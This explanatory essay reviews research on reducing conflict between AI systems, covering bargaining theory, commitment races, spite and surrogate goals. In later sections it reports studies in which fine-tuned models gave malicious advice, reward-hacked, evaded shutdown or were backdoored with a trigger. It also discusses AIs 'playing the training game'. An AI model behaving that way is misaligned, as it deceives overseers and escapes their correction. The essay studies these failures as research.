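# Where researchers have intervened to reduce conflict between AI systems, why, and with what effect

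## What is conflict between AI systems, and who has tried to reduce it?

Conflict between AI systems, or AI conflict, is fighting, sabotage or carried-out threats between AI systems, or between groups that rely on them, when some other outcome would have been better for all sides. The researchers who study it mostly focus on future AI agents with enough independence and resources to make demands of one another on behalf of companies, governments or themselves. Since about 2016, a small group of them has looked for ways to make such conflict rarer or less destructive, mainly by influencing how developers train, test and deploy AI systems before any high-stakes dispute begins.

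Automated systems can already do damage by interacting. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major part. The crash involved no dispute, whereas AI conflict in the narrower sense starts from one, which the parties first try to settle by bargaining. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects. Two AI systems might bargain over how to share computing power, over a legal settlement, or over the document that sets out how a jointly trained successor should behave. If they fail to agree, each does whatever it would do without a deal, which may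 be leaving the resource alone or attacking.

"Better for all of them" refers only to the parties to the dispute, so less conflict between AI systems is not necessarily better for everyone else. As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, pricing programs that collude instead of competing are also cooperating, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

The standard account of conflict as failed bargaining comes from the study of war. The political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen when both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. They could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance to whatever settlement the war would eventually produce.

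Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes the point with simple numbers. Two sides dispute 100 units, and either can start a war. If they fight, each side loses 20 units and has a 50% chance of winning the whole 100. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 units from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them between 30 and 70.

The same holds for unequal opponents. Let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. A will accept any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will accept any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The deals in between make up the bargaining range, and its width is the combined cost of the war, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A wins 80% of the time, the range moves up to between 60 and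 100 units for A but doesn't get narrower. A more destructive war leaves more room for a deal, so a catastrophic war between AI systems would be harder to explain than a skirmish.

Fearon's argument assumes that the prize is divisible (or that the parties can compensate each other in some other way), that neither side seeks risk, and that their estimates of who would win are roughly compatible. If each is certain of victory, each values war at 100 − 20 = 80, and no split of 100 gives both sides 80. Even if each puts its own chances at only 70%, each expects 50 from fighting, and an even split is the only one both would accept. Fearon traces war between rational states mainly to private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and to promises that neither can trust the other to keep.

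### Commitments, threats, spite and delegates

A commitment binds one's own future behaviour in a way that others can believe. The usual example, which also appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, is the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

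AI systems might be better than people at proving they are committed to a course of action. An AI system could hand a negotiation to a second program whose instructions outsiders can audit, or change its own goals through further training and let others check the result. It could also make conditional commitments, such as promising to cooperate if and only if the other side has made the same promise. People can make conditional promises too, but they have a hard time proving that they mean them.

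A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it concedes to a demand. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann gives the example of Bob, who tells Alice he will kill her unless she gives him money. Alice loses only the money if she pays, but the outcome is far worse if she refuses and Bob kills her. Killing her no longer gets him the money, and he may do it only because he had committed himself to it or wants others to believe his future threats. Telling a threat from an ordinary offer of trade is harder than this example suggests, and Baumann thinks detecting threats reliably may itself be an important research problem.

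Spite is a preference for another party being worse off, for its own sake. Fearon's puzzle arises only for parties who don't enjoy fighting. Suppose instead that each side in his example counts every unit the other receives as half a unit lost to itself. The least that either will accept then rises from 30 to about 43, and the range of possible deals shrinks from 40 units wide to about 13. If each minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, no split is left that both strictly prefer to war, even though neither has misjudged the odds or broken a promise.

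With AI, bargaining through a representative, or delegated bargaining, may become the norm. Allan Dafoe helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation and was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when he spoke to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He expects people to want a faithful delegate in a negotiation rather than a nice one. He therefore thinks the pleasant manner of today's chatbots towards individual users is weak evidence of how such systems will treat each other when they negotiate. A delegate can also appoint its own delegates, which can cause bargaining to fail even without spite or disagreement about who would win.

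The clearest example is in the April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity. In it, two AI systems compete for a resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it whatever happens, but the other system can verify this commitment only after a delay. Each might reasonably hope to commit first and leave its rival to settle for 40%. So both bind their successors before learning that the other has done the same, and the successors' demands add up to 120% of the resource.

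Either demand alone would have been tolerable, because 40 is still better than war if fighting is worth 30 to each side, as in Fearon's example. The demands lead to war only when both are made. An obvious fix is for each system to add an escape clause that drops its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. CLR doubts that this will always work, because a system may reason that a rival that knows about the clause will exploit it by demanding more, and so decide it is safer to leave the clause out.

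How much weight to put on this example depends on what future systems will be able to prove to each other, which nobody knows yet. CLR says only that powerful AIs *might* be able to make credible commitments. Dafoe sees reasons to expect that they won't. A bargainer has little reason to let its opponent inspect its internal workings, and even a system that did so could hide a backdoor, a small trigger that changes its behaviour completely. Poor verification would not remove the problem, however, since the two systems in the example collide because each learns too late what the other has done. DiGiovanni, who also wrote the CLR agenda, acknowledges that his own model of such bargaining is simplified. It assumes two parties, fully credible commitments and no private information, and it leaves out the choices of human developers. Leaving out developers is a large omission for anyone who wants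 to know what can be done, because developers would have to carry out most of the proposed remedies.

### Who works on this, and why

Three organisations account for much of the work, and they come to it from different directions.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is interested in conflict between AI systems for ethical reasons. On its *About us* page, CLR says its main ethical concern is reducing involuntary suffering, including in animals and possible artificial minds, and that large amounts of happiness can't easily outweigh extreme suffering. Its concern with AI is therefore about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomically large scale. Bargaining theory is relevant because threats could lead to such suffering. Someone who wants a threat to work aims it at whatever the target most wants to prevent, and if the target cares about people, that may be their death or torment.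 In its 2024 agenda on measurement, CLR named the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI agents as its primary worry. A reader who doesn't share CLR's view of suffering can still want to avoid wars between AI systems, but might rank the problem lower against other dangers from AI.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a grant-making charity, has the wider aim of supporting research on the skills that help people, machines and organisations cooperate. The 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* inspired the Foundation, and conflict is only one part of its field, alongside everyday matters such as traffic and scheduling. Dafoe distinguishes these skills from good nature. A skilled cooperator finds the deal that both sides prefer and ensures that both keep to it, whoever it is working for. The Foundation recognises that an AI system able to commit itself to honouring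 agreements could use the same ability to make coercive threats. It therefore tries to fund research that advances the beneficial uses faster than the harmful ones.

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University works on theory. Its director, Vincent Conitzer, told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, that the lab's goal is a game theory suited to advanced autonomous agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld use an example to show why they think good intentions in each system won't be enough. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the whole is only as good as the worse part. Both agents care almost entirely about overall quality, with a small bonus for being the one who chose lower. If both pick 7, each scores 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while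 its partner stays at 7 scores 10. At every level above 0, an agent gains by going one lower than its partner, so the only equilibrium (the only pair of choices that neither agent would want to change alone) is 0 and 0, where each scores 2. The agents aren't fighting, and the effect depends on a rather artificial bonus, but the example shows that two systems with nearly the same goal can end up achieving almost none of it.

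The three groups have different motives, but they share people and funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Conitzer's lab $500,000 to get started, and Conitzer is one of its advisers. Jesse Clifton led CLR until January 2025 and has since served as a trustee of the Foundation while working for Macroscopic Ventures, which funds both CLR and the Foundation. Caspar Oesterheld began his work on threats at CLR and continued it at Carnegie Mellon. Nathaniel Sauerberg had been a fellow at CLR and a visitor at the lab before he spoke at the Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* seminar in March 2026. Because of these ties, agreement among the groups on a priority should count as closer to one opinion than three.

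### What they chose to work on

The first idea for reducing conflict between AI systems was the surrogate goal, a harmless goal that an agent adopts in addition to its own so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it originally cared about. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a Center on Long-Term Risk page that collects writing on the topic, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's 2017 post introduced the idea and its name publicly.

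The scope widened in 2019 and 2020. According to the list of publications in the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) *Research*, Daniel Kokotajlo described "commitment races" in 2019, in which each party hurries to bind itself before the others do and some bind themselves disastrously early. In 2020 CLR published a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on international relations, behavioural economics and machine learning and looked for technical and governance measures. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared the same year. In 2021 Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into a theory of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise.

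By 2022 the CLR researchers were asking whether technical work aimed specifically at conflict was worth doing. Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni set out conditions that would have to hold for such work to achieve more than general progress in capability and alignment would anyway. A year later Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé proposed making AIs less likely to be spiteful, which might help even if developers fail to make AI systems do what their overseers want. The researchers then turned to measurement. Mia Taylor's 2024 agenda was part of that work, and CLR now marks it as superseded.

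The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual review and fundraiser 2025* describes two lines of work that CLR has had since 2025. One concerns model personas, the characters that a language model can take on. This work studies how training shapes a model's character in general, and is only indirectly about bargaining. It began with an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. CLR regards malicious personas as an especially worrying kind of failure from the standpoint of s-risks, and its *Summer Update 2026* reports a decision to concentrate on them. The other line, safe Pareto improvements, descends from CLR's first idea of ten years ago, and CLR now focuses more on what AI companies might do to keep that option open.

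These researchers have tried to intervene in five places. The first two need a developer to act, but outsiders can intervene in the last three themselves.

- How developers train models, and in particular whether training leaves a model spiteful or quick to threaten.
- What companies allow their models to commit to, including which promises, threats and binding instructions to successors a model may make for a user.
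- Tests of conflict-prone behaviour, such as how readily a model escalates a dispute or locks in a demand.
- Foundational game theory, which asks what agents that can read each other's code or bind themselves in new ways could achieve.
- Governance reports, which bring the risk of conflict between AI systems to the attention of governments and international bodies.

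## Why work on conflict separately from alignment and capability?

Work aimed specifically at conflict could be pointless for two reasons. AI systems able to start a catastrophic war might also be clever enough to avoid one, so ordinary progress in capability would solve the problem. Or unwanted wars might all come from systems that weren't doing what their overseers intended, so alignment research would solve it. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out what would have to be true for conflict research to add anything. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task, and it covers only technical work, not governance.

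Their argument needs both of the following to hold:

- Capability is not enough. Either AIs that can fight a costly war sometimes lack the means to avoid it, or at least one of them doesn't regard the war as costly.
- Alignment is not the whole answer. Either AIs that are trying to do what their overseers want (intent alignment) could still end up in wars those overseers would reject, or developers can make war less likely even among AIs that aren't aligned.

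Clifton and his co-authors are concerned with wars that none of the humans behind the AIs would endorse after proper reflection. They don't count approval at the time as endorsement, because an AI might by then have distorted its overseer's judgement. They admit that this standard is vague. It also excludes much of what people fear about AI in war. If a government orders an unjustified attack and its AI obeys, the fault is in human motives, which neither alignment research nor conflict research as they define it tries to correct.

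### Would capable AIs still fight?

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second part of the series, builds on Fearon's explanations of war and matches each cause of conflict to something AI designers might do about it.

| Cause | Example | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A state attacks because it wrongly expects its rival to give in | AIs that can prove how strong and how willing to fight they are |
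| Inability to commit | A state attacks a rising rival that can't bind itself to stay peaceful | AIs that can make binding agreements |
| Miscoordination | Each side binds itself to demand more than half | More cautious reasoning about commitments, and fallbacks such as surrogate goals |
| Conflict-prone preferences | An AI values its rival's losses | Training that doesn't reward spite, and methods for finding and removing it |

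Fearon's dispute over 100 units can show how private information causes wars. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would cost side A 20 units, but A doesn't know whether it would cost side B 20 or 40. A tough B, with costs of 20, expects 30 units from war and will accept nothing less. A weak B, with costs of 40, will settle for 10. If A offers 30, it keeps 70 for certain. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 if B is weak but gets a war worth only 30 if B is tough. A does better on average with the low offer when it puts the chance that B is weak above two-thirds. If B turns out to be tough, that offer leads to a war that A would have avoided had it known B's costs.

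If B could prove that it was tough, A would offer 30 and there would be no war. A weak B couldn't hide by keeping quiet, because A would take silence as a sign of weakness. But proof may expose too much. For example, a state that opens its arsenal to inspectors might also reveal a secret weapon or a fatal vulnerability. Clifton suggests that AIs could avoid this by making copies of themselves, letting the copies inspect each other, and having them report only the information the bargain requires.

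Countries can go to war because they can't commit to keeping an agreement, even if everyone is fully informed. A country that expects its neighbour to outgrow it may attack now, because the neighbour can't commit to being generous once it is stronger. Two countries could agree to draw lots for a holy site that they can't divide, but the loser would have no reason to hand the site over.

Clifton isn't sure that making AIs better at proving things and keeping promises would reduce the losses from conflict. A perfect ability to do both might remove both causes, but smaller improvements could increase the losses. If commitments become somewhat more credible, more AIs may commit to carrying out threats, and more threats may end in harm. Clifton says that some of CLR's internal game-theoretic modelling supports this, but outsiders can't easily assess that modelling.

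Stronger commitments can also make miscoordination worse. Fearon left miscoordination out because he assumed that rational parties will settle on an efficient outcome if there is one. CLR's example of the two 60% demands shows how this assumption can fail. One remedy is to commit in layers, so that if two demands clash, the AIs bargain again under rules they have already accepted.

Conflict-prone preferences make all the other causes worse by narrowing the bargaining range. Besides spite, Clifton lists a taste for risk and "unforgivingness", the preference for punishing an opponent indefinitely over accepting the wrong settlement. AIs might acquire such preferences from training that rewards them for beating one another, or by misreading people. Human negotiators often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, even when a deal would help both. An AI that learns from their behaviour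 could mistake this error for spite and learn to be spiteful.

Very advanced AIs might not solve all of these problems for themselves. Dafoe calls the view that they will the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", and Clifton takes it seriously. For example, AIs might inspect copies of one another until they were satisfied, or jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. But AIs may be able to start a destructive war well before they can build such a successor. An AI that took the time to make itself transparent might also fall behind a rival that didn't. Much later, AI civilisations might be so complex that one could only learn how willing another was to fight by running resource-intensive simulations of it.

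Most of these replies concern AIs that can't yet prove things or bind themselves reliably. *Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers the harder case of two AIs, Alice and Bob, with perfectly credible commitments and no problem of private information. Bob could avoid a conflict by reading Alice's commitment before making his own. But Alice has a reason to write her commitment so that it demands more from an opponent who looks first, because looking suggests that he is ready to adjust. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and risk a war. An escape clause would be no safer, for the reason CLR gives in the 60% example.

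Alice and Bob also can't rely on thinking alike. Two AIs with the same theory of rational choice may still model the dispute differently or pay attention to different evidence. Macé and colleagues also note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that even arbitrarily capable agents may start from different prior beliefs, and so make incompatible demands. Bob's past behaviour would be some guide, but perhaps a poor one, because the dispute would have far higher stakes than any in his record.

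DiGiovanni doesn't think such clashes are inevitable, and his argument doesn't show how often they would happen. It works only if Bob finds the risk of war tolerable, and the worse the war would be, the stronger his reason to look first. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni also concedes that advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without outside help. The sceptic therefore seems to be right about a good deal. The main remaining worry is that early mistakes, by AIs or by people, could prevent later systems from using what they would otherwise have worked out.

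### Would alignment be enough?

Some of the causes in the table are plainly alignment problems. An AI that picks up a spiteful streak nobody wanted is misaligned, and researchers who look for that streak in its internal workings are doing alignment research. Clifton and colleagues therefore asked what could still go wrong with systems that really are trying to do what their overseers want. They set out the answer as a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could produce it. In words, it comes to this:

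(a missing cooperative ability *or* a misunderstood preference) *and* failed consultation → a war that the overseers would not endorse

An AI might lack the ability to make a peaceful promise believable. It might also misunderstand its overseer's preferences, for example by underestimating how bad the overseer would consider a war, or by misjudging how the overseer would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem before settling on an answer.

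Neither failure is enough to cause a war by itself, because an aligned AI should check with its overseer before doing anything irreversible. Clifton and colleagues describe several ways that safeguard could fail. The AIs may already have locked in designs that can't disclose information or make commitments, and an overseer's instructions can't restore those abilities. An AI may have unintentionally changed its overseer's preferences, so that the overseer approves of something they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe may have left no overseer able to step in.

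DiGiovanni gives an example of the last case. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would make further fighting less harmful. An exception for that situation would have little downside, but the developers would have to think of it beforehand.

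Every war in the tree requires both a failure by the AI and a failure of consultation, so reliable consultation would prevent them all. Much of the disagreement over whether alignment is enough should therefore be about how reliable consultation will be. It is easy to overrate, because asking an overseer helps only if the overseer knows what to say. An overseer who has never heard of commitment races might well approve a binding demand for 60% of a resource, and the AI would still have done everything that intent alignment requires.

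### What could survive a failure of alignment?

Making war between AIs less likely would be worth something even if alignment fails, because a war between misaligned AIs could have results worse than human extinction, such as suffering on a vast scale. Clifton and colleagues admitted that a misaligned system's behaviour in conflict seemed hard to steer, but thought that coarse changes to its goals had a better chance of lasting than detailed rules for bargaining.

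Their reasoning concerns an AI that acquires an unintended goal during training. The AI may later realise that it is being trained and start behaving well to get good scores, which alignment researchers call "playing the training game". After that, its good behaviour is only weak evidence about its goal, and further training may do little to change that goal. Developers would therefore have to influence the AI earlier, when they can't predict which of many possible goals it will end up with.

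Developers may be able to make coarse changes that reduce conflict without knowing which goals training has produced. For example, if they keep whichever of two AIs scores higher, each AI benefits from lowering the other's score, whatever the AIs come to value. Developers can remove this pressure towards spite by no longer selecting AIs on relative score. Clifton and colleagues compare this with human evolution. An observer might have struggled to predict which things people would come to care about as stand-ins for reproductive success, but might have foreseen that people would sometimes want to help others get those things and sometimes want to stop them.

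A detailed rule looks more fragile. An AI may learn in training never to bind a successor before checking what its rivals have done, but if it has goals of its own, it can drop the rule whenever breaking it seems to serve those goals.

The case for coarse changes is tentative. Nobody knows how much time developers would have before an AI started playing the training game. Spite towards one training partner is less dangerous than spite towards everyone. Clifton and colleagues think spite is more likely to spread if an AI trains in several environments that encourage it, because learning to work out what others want and prevent it is simpler than learning to spite each opponent separately. In 2022 they supported this with reasoning and an analogy, not with experiments on AI. The later experiment with insecure code, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, shows that narrow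 training can change a model's character broadly, but it did not test whether such a change survives once a model is playing the training game.

### Two priorities, and the case for waiting

Clifton and colleagues ended with two priorities, one mainly for the case where alignment succeeds and one that could also help if it fails.

For aligned systems, they wanted guidance, perhaps a manual for overseers, that would keep AIs and their overseers from locking in disastrous bargaining decisions. Nobody has to solve bargaining theory first. The guidance is meant to start early teams of humans and AIs off well enough that further thought improves their decisions instead of committing them to bad ones. It might discourage some lines of thought altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

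The other priority was research into where conflict-seeking preferences come from and how to train AIs without them. This research could make a misaligned AI less dangerous, and if alignment succeeds, it would still help developers see which failures of cooperation AIs are prone to. Improving AIs' ability to prove claims and make commitments did not become a priority, which fits Clifton's doubts that small improvements would help. DiGiovanni has since left private information out of his bargaining model because he doesn't expect including it to change which interventions look most promising.

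The Center on Long-Term Risk's two lines of work, on model personas and safe Pareto improvements, still follow the same division.

However, keeping AIs from committing themselves early can also prevent useful deals. The research group Forethought argues in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some deals that would benefit everyone depend on shared uncertainty about the future. For instance, two states that don't know which of them will lead in AI might both promise to share the gains, as insurance against falling behind. Once one has pulled ahead, it has much less reason to sign. Guidance for AIs would therefore have to distinguish such deals from reckless demands, because advising against all early commitments would rule out both.

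If aligned AIs arrive, they will probably do research on conflict much faster than people can, which is a reason to leave the research to them. Clifton and colleagues largely agree, and recommend giving less priority to questions that can wait and more to how people should use AI assistants to reduce conflict. But they see two situations in which waiting would fail. First, early decisions may bind later, wiser systems. Second, AIs may become irreversibly misaligned before they can contribute much to the research. People would then never get trustworthy assistants, and would already have missed their best chance to influence the AIs' preferences.

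Work outside CLR also supports the idea that early choices persist. James Tillman's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, listed in Forethought's *Our research*, describes four things that could carry today's rules for AI behaviour into far more capable models: training data, company processes, user habits and public expectations. If Tillman is right, getting the rules right early matters more, but a bad rule about bargaining would be as hard to remove as a good one.

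In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that, in his experience, current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, but that the range of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly. CLR is therefore preparing to hand questions over to AI, partly by building a benchmark to test which tasks it can trust AI with. DiGiovanni expects checking AI's work to be one of the main bottlenecks, because people can't quickly tell a sound conceptual argument from one that only looks sound. He worries less about sabotage by a misaligned assistant, because safe Pareto improvements should leave every party better off, so the assistant would have no clear reason to obstruct them.

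The case for waiting is therefore stronger than it was in 2022, at least for pure theory. It is much weaker for decisions that developers will make before good assistants are available, such as how to train the next models and which commitments to let them make.

### A dispute about probabilities

Clifton and his co-authors expected few people to deny that work on conflict *could* make a difference. They expected the real disagreements to be about how likely and how large various conflicts are, how far people can influence them without first solving alignment, and how well particular measures work. They estimate none of these in the series. They assume that the expected losses are large enough to be worth thinking about, and conclude that conflict research deserves some portion of the effort that goes into existential AI safety. They leave open whether alignment research would reduce conflict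 more.

The case for conflict research depends heavily on the missing estimates. To use made-up numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic war between aligned AIs, and a research programme on conflict would prevent a tenth of such wars, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the same money spent on alignment would lower the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 0.2 points, alignment is the better investment unless the war would be more than twice as bad as that catastrophe. Someone whose greatest fear is that AIs will create suffering to carry out threats may well think it would be. Clifton and colleagues accept that the case for their work seems stronger for people who prioritise s-risks.

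## Can training make models less spiteful and less ready to threaten?

A single number can express how spiteful an agent is. Suppose the agent tries to maximise

own reward − *w* × rival's reward

If the weight *w* is 0, the agent's objective counts only its own payoff. If *w* is 1, each unit its rival gains offsets one unit the agent gains.

Suppose an agent can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 and its rival's by 3. A developer who keeps the agents with the highest absolute scores will tend to remove this behaviour, because it lowers the agent's score. But if the developer sets two agents against each other and keeps whichever scores more, the action helps the agent, because it gains 2 units on its rival. An agent that is already spiteful, and values each unit its rival loses at *w*, values the action at −1 + 3*w*, so it will act whenever *w* is more than one third.

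The same action could also carry out a threat. An agent without spite would rather not spend 1 unit to punish a rival for refusing a demand, so the rival may refuse despite the threat. An agent with a spite weight above one third wants to carry out the punishment, and a rival who knows this will believe the threat even without a binding commitment. Spite also makes ordinary deals harder to reach, because it narrows the range of terms both sides would accept.

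### How training could reward spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists relative scoring as one of four ways in which training could produce a spiteful AI. It uses "spiteful" broadly, to cover vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group as well as a general wish to harm. Relative scoring encourages spite most when an agent has only one rival. If a developer compares an agent with the average of five rivals, an agent that gives up 1 point to take 3 from one of them lowers that average by only 0.6, which doesn't make up for the point it lost.

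Spite can also benefit an agent by changing how its opponents behave. In the game of chicken, other drivers usually give way to one who would enjoy a crash. Training on many games of this kind could favour spiteful agents, but only if their opponents can recognise the spite. In the game-theoretic models that Macé and colleagues draw on, hidden preferences about other players don't give an agent this advantage.

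A model that learns by imitating people may also pick up spite from them. Human demonstrators sometimes retaliate when it does them no good, and players in economic experiments take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again.

The remaining route is misgeneralisation, where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a betrayal for ever. Since no agent betrays another, the punishment never happens during training and isn't corrected, even if it is far too harsh.

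The proposed remedies address these causes. Developers could score agents on absolute performance, reward them partly for benefiting others, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could remove games like chicken from training, filter spiteful examples out of the data, and tell human demonstrators how to behave in disputes. They could also search for situations that provoke a model into conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there.

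Some of these changes may take few resources, but a developer needs to know what to remove. An AI that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit, so the developer has to distinguish punishment meant to deter from punishment that the AI wants for its own sake. Macé and colleagues did not yet have a good test for this. They also considered it necessary to show that their changes wouldn't make AIs much less competitive.

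Reducing spite could backfire, because opponents who see that an aligned AI has become less spiteful may offer it worse deals. Macé and his co-authors expect this effect to be small, since opponents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may already have committed themselves. They judge the work "moderately more likely" to help than to harm. But if opponents can't see spite, it can't intimidate them either, so one of the four routes to spite matters less. Their argument works best if agents can read each other's preferences in training but not after deployment.

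### Training on games with a fixed total

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are a natural suspect, but the algebra shows that they don't favour spite in the way that relative scoring does. If the total is *C*, the rival's reward is *C* minus the agent's own, and the spiteful objective becomes

(1 + *w*) × own reward − *w* × *C*

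The second term is fixed, so for any *w* above −1 the agent ranks its options in the same order. An agent that wants to win, one that wants its rival to lose and even one that mildly wishes its rival well will all play the same way, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart. How the agent behaves in a dispute where both sides could gain depends on which of these motives it happened to learn, which only experiments can determine.

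The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has run such experiments, with grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. Its researchers first considered how the goals a model forms early in training affect its later behaviour. In the experiment most relevant to spite, they then investigated whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) on constant-sum games makes models spiteful in other settings. CLR described this work as not yet published in its review of 2025, and its research page lists no results from it among the 2026 publications.

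Maxime Riché and co-authors argue in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a 2026 post listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that rewards don't fully determine the motives a model learns. Developers might therefore be able to influence why a model does something without stopping it from earning high rewards. If that is right, they could keep competitive games in training while discouraging models from playing them out of spite. The argument has not yet been tested on spite.

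### From spite to malicious characters

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since moved its experimental work from spite to personas. Separately from its concern about s-risks, CLR finds personas useful for predicting how a model will apply what it learned in one setting to another.

The starting point was the insecure-code experiment, which Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers from CLR, published in 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*. They took models that had already learned to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that had an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned politics, medicine or AI.

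The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Some answers were malicious or deceptive. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. According to a later version of the work in *Nature*, as many as 50% of answers were misaligned. A model that answered one question maliciously could still answer the next one well.

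Two controls helped to narrow down the cause. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the original team also trained models on secure answers to the same requests, and these models stayed aligned. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed aligned when the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code alone therefore didn't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. The team also planted a backdoor by using insecure code in training only when the request contained a trigger, and the resulting models were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

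Other researchers have found the same effect after training on data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice in various fields made GPT-4o more misaligned than insecure code did, and that subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on bad advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% to 34.5% after training on medical, financial and sports data. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions and scoring differ, but the effect is well established.

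The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran follow-ups with milder training data. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Mia Taylor and colleagues, used more than a thousand examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored. In one, a user says that a glossary will be judged by its number of entries, and the model pads it with near-duplicates. The tasks were harmless, yet after training GPT-4.1 fantasised about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and evaded shutdown. Anders Cairns Woodruff used still milder data, training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. The model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, according to CLR's summary, while training on popular tastes had no such effect.

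The simplest explanation, that training on bad deeds teaches a model that it is bad, doesn't easily account for Woodruff's result, because liking out-of-tune recorder solos harms nobody. The model may associate unusual tastes with unpleasant characters, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

None of the training sets behind these results contained a rival, a contest or a threat. If a model can become spiteful as part of becoming generally malicious, removing competitive games from training won't be enough to prevent spite. Developers would also have to watch for flawed data of almost any kind.

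### Inoculation prompting

One response is to change what a model learns from flawed data without removing the data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), do this in four steps:

1. Take training examples that show a wanted trait and an unwanted one together.
2. Put an instruction in front of each example that asks for the unwanted trait.
3. Fine-tune the model on the altered examples as usual.
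4. Remove the instruction before using the model.

The researchers first tested inoculation on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems that had been rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English, still often in capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, it often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

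Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the data less surprising. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes a Spanish answer likely, so training doesn't need to change the model's general behaviour to produce one. Two of their checks support this. A placebo instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour gave no protection. And after they taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching instruction for Alice, who speaks in capitals, worked less well.

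Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a habit learned from narrow training spreads into a model's general character. Adding the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training sharply reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow task, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it.

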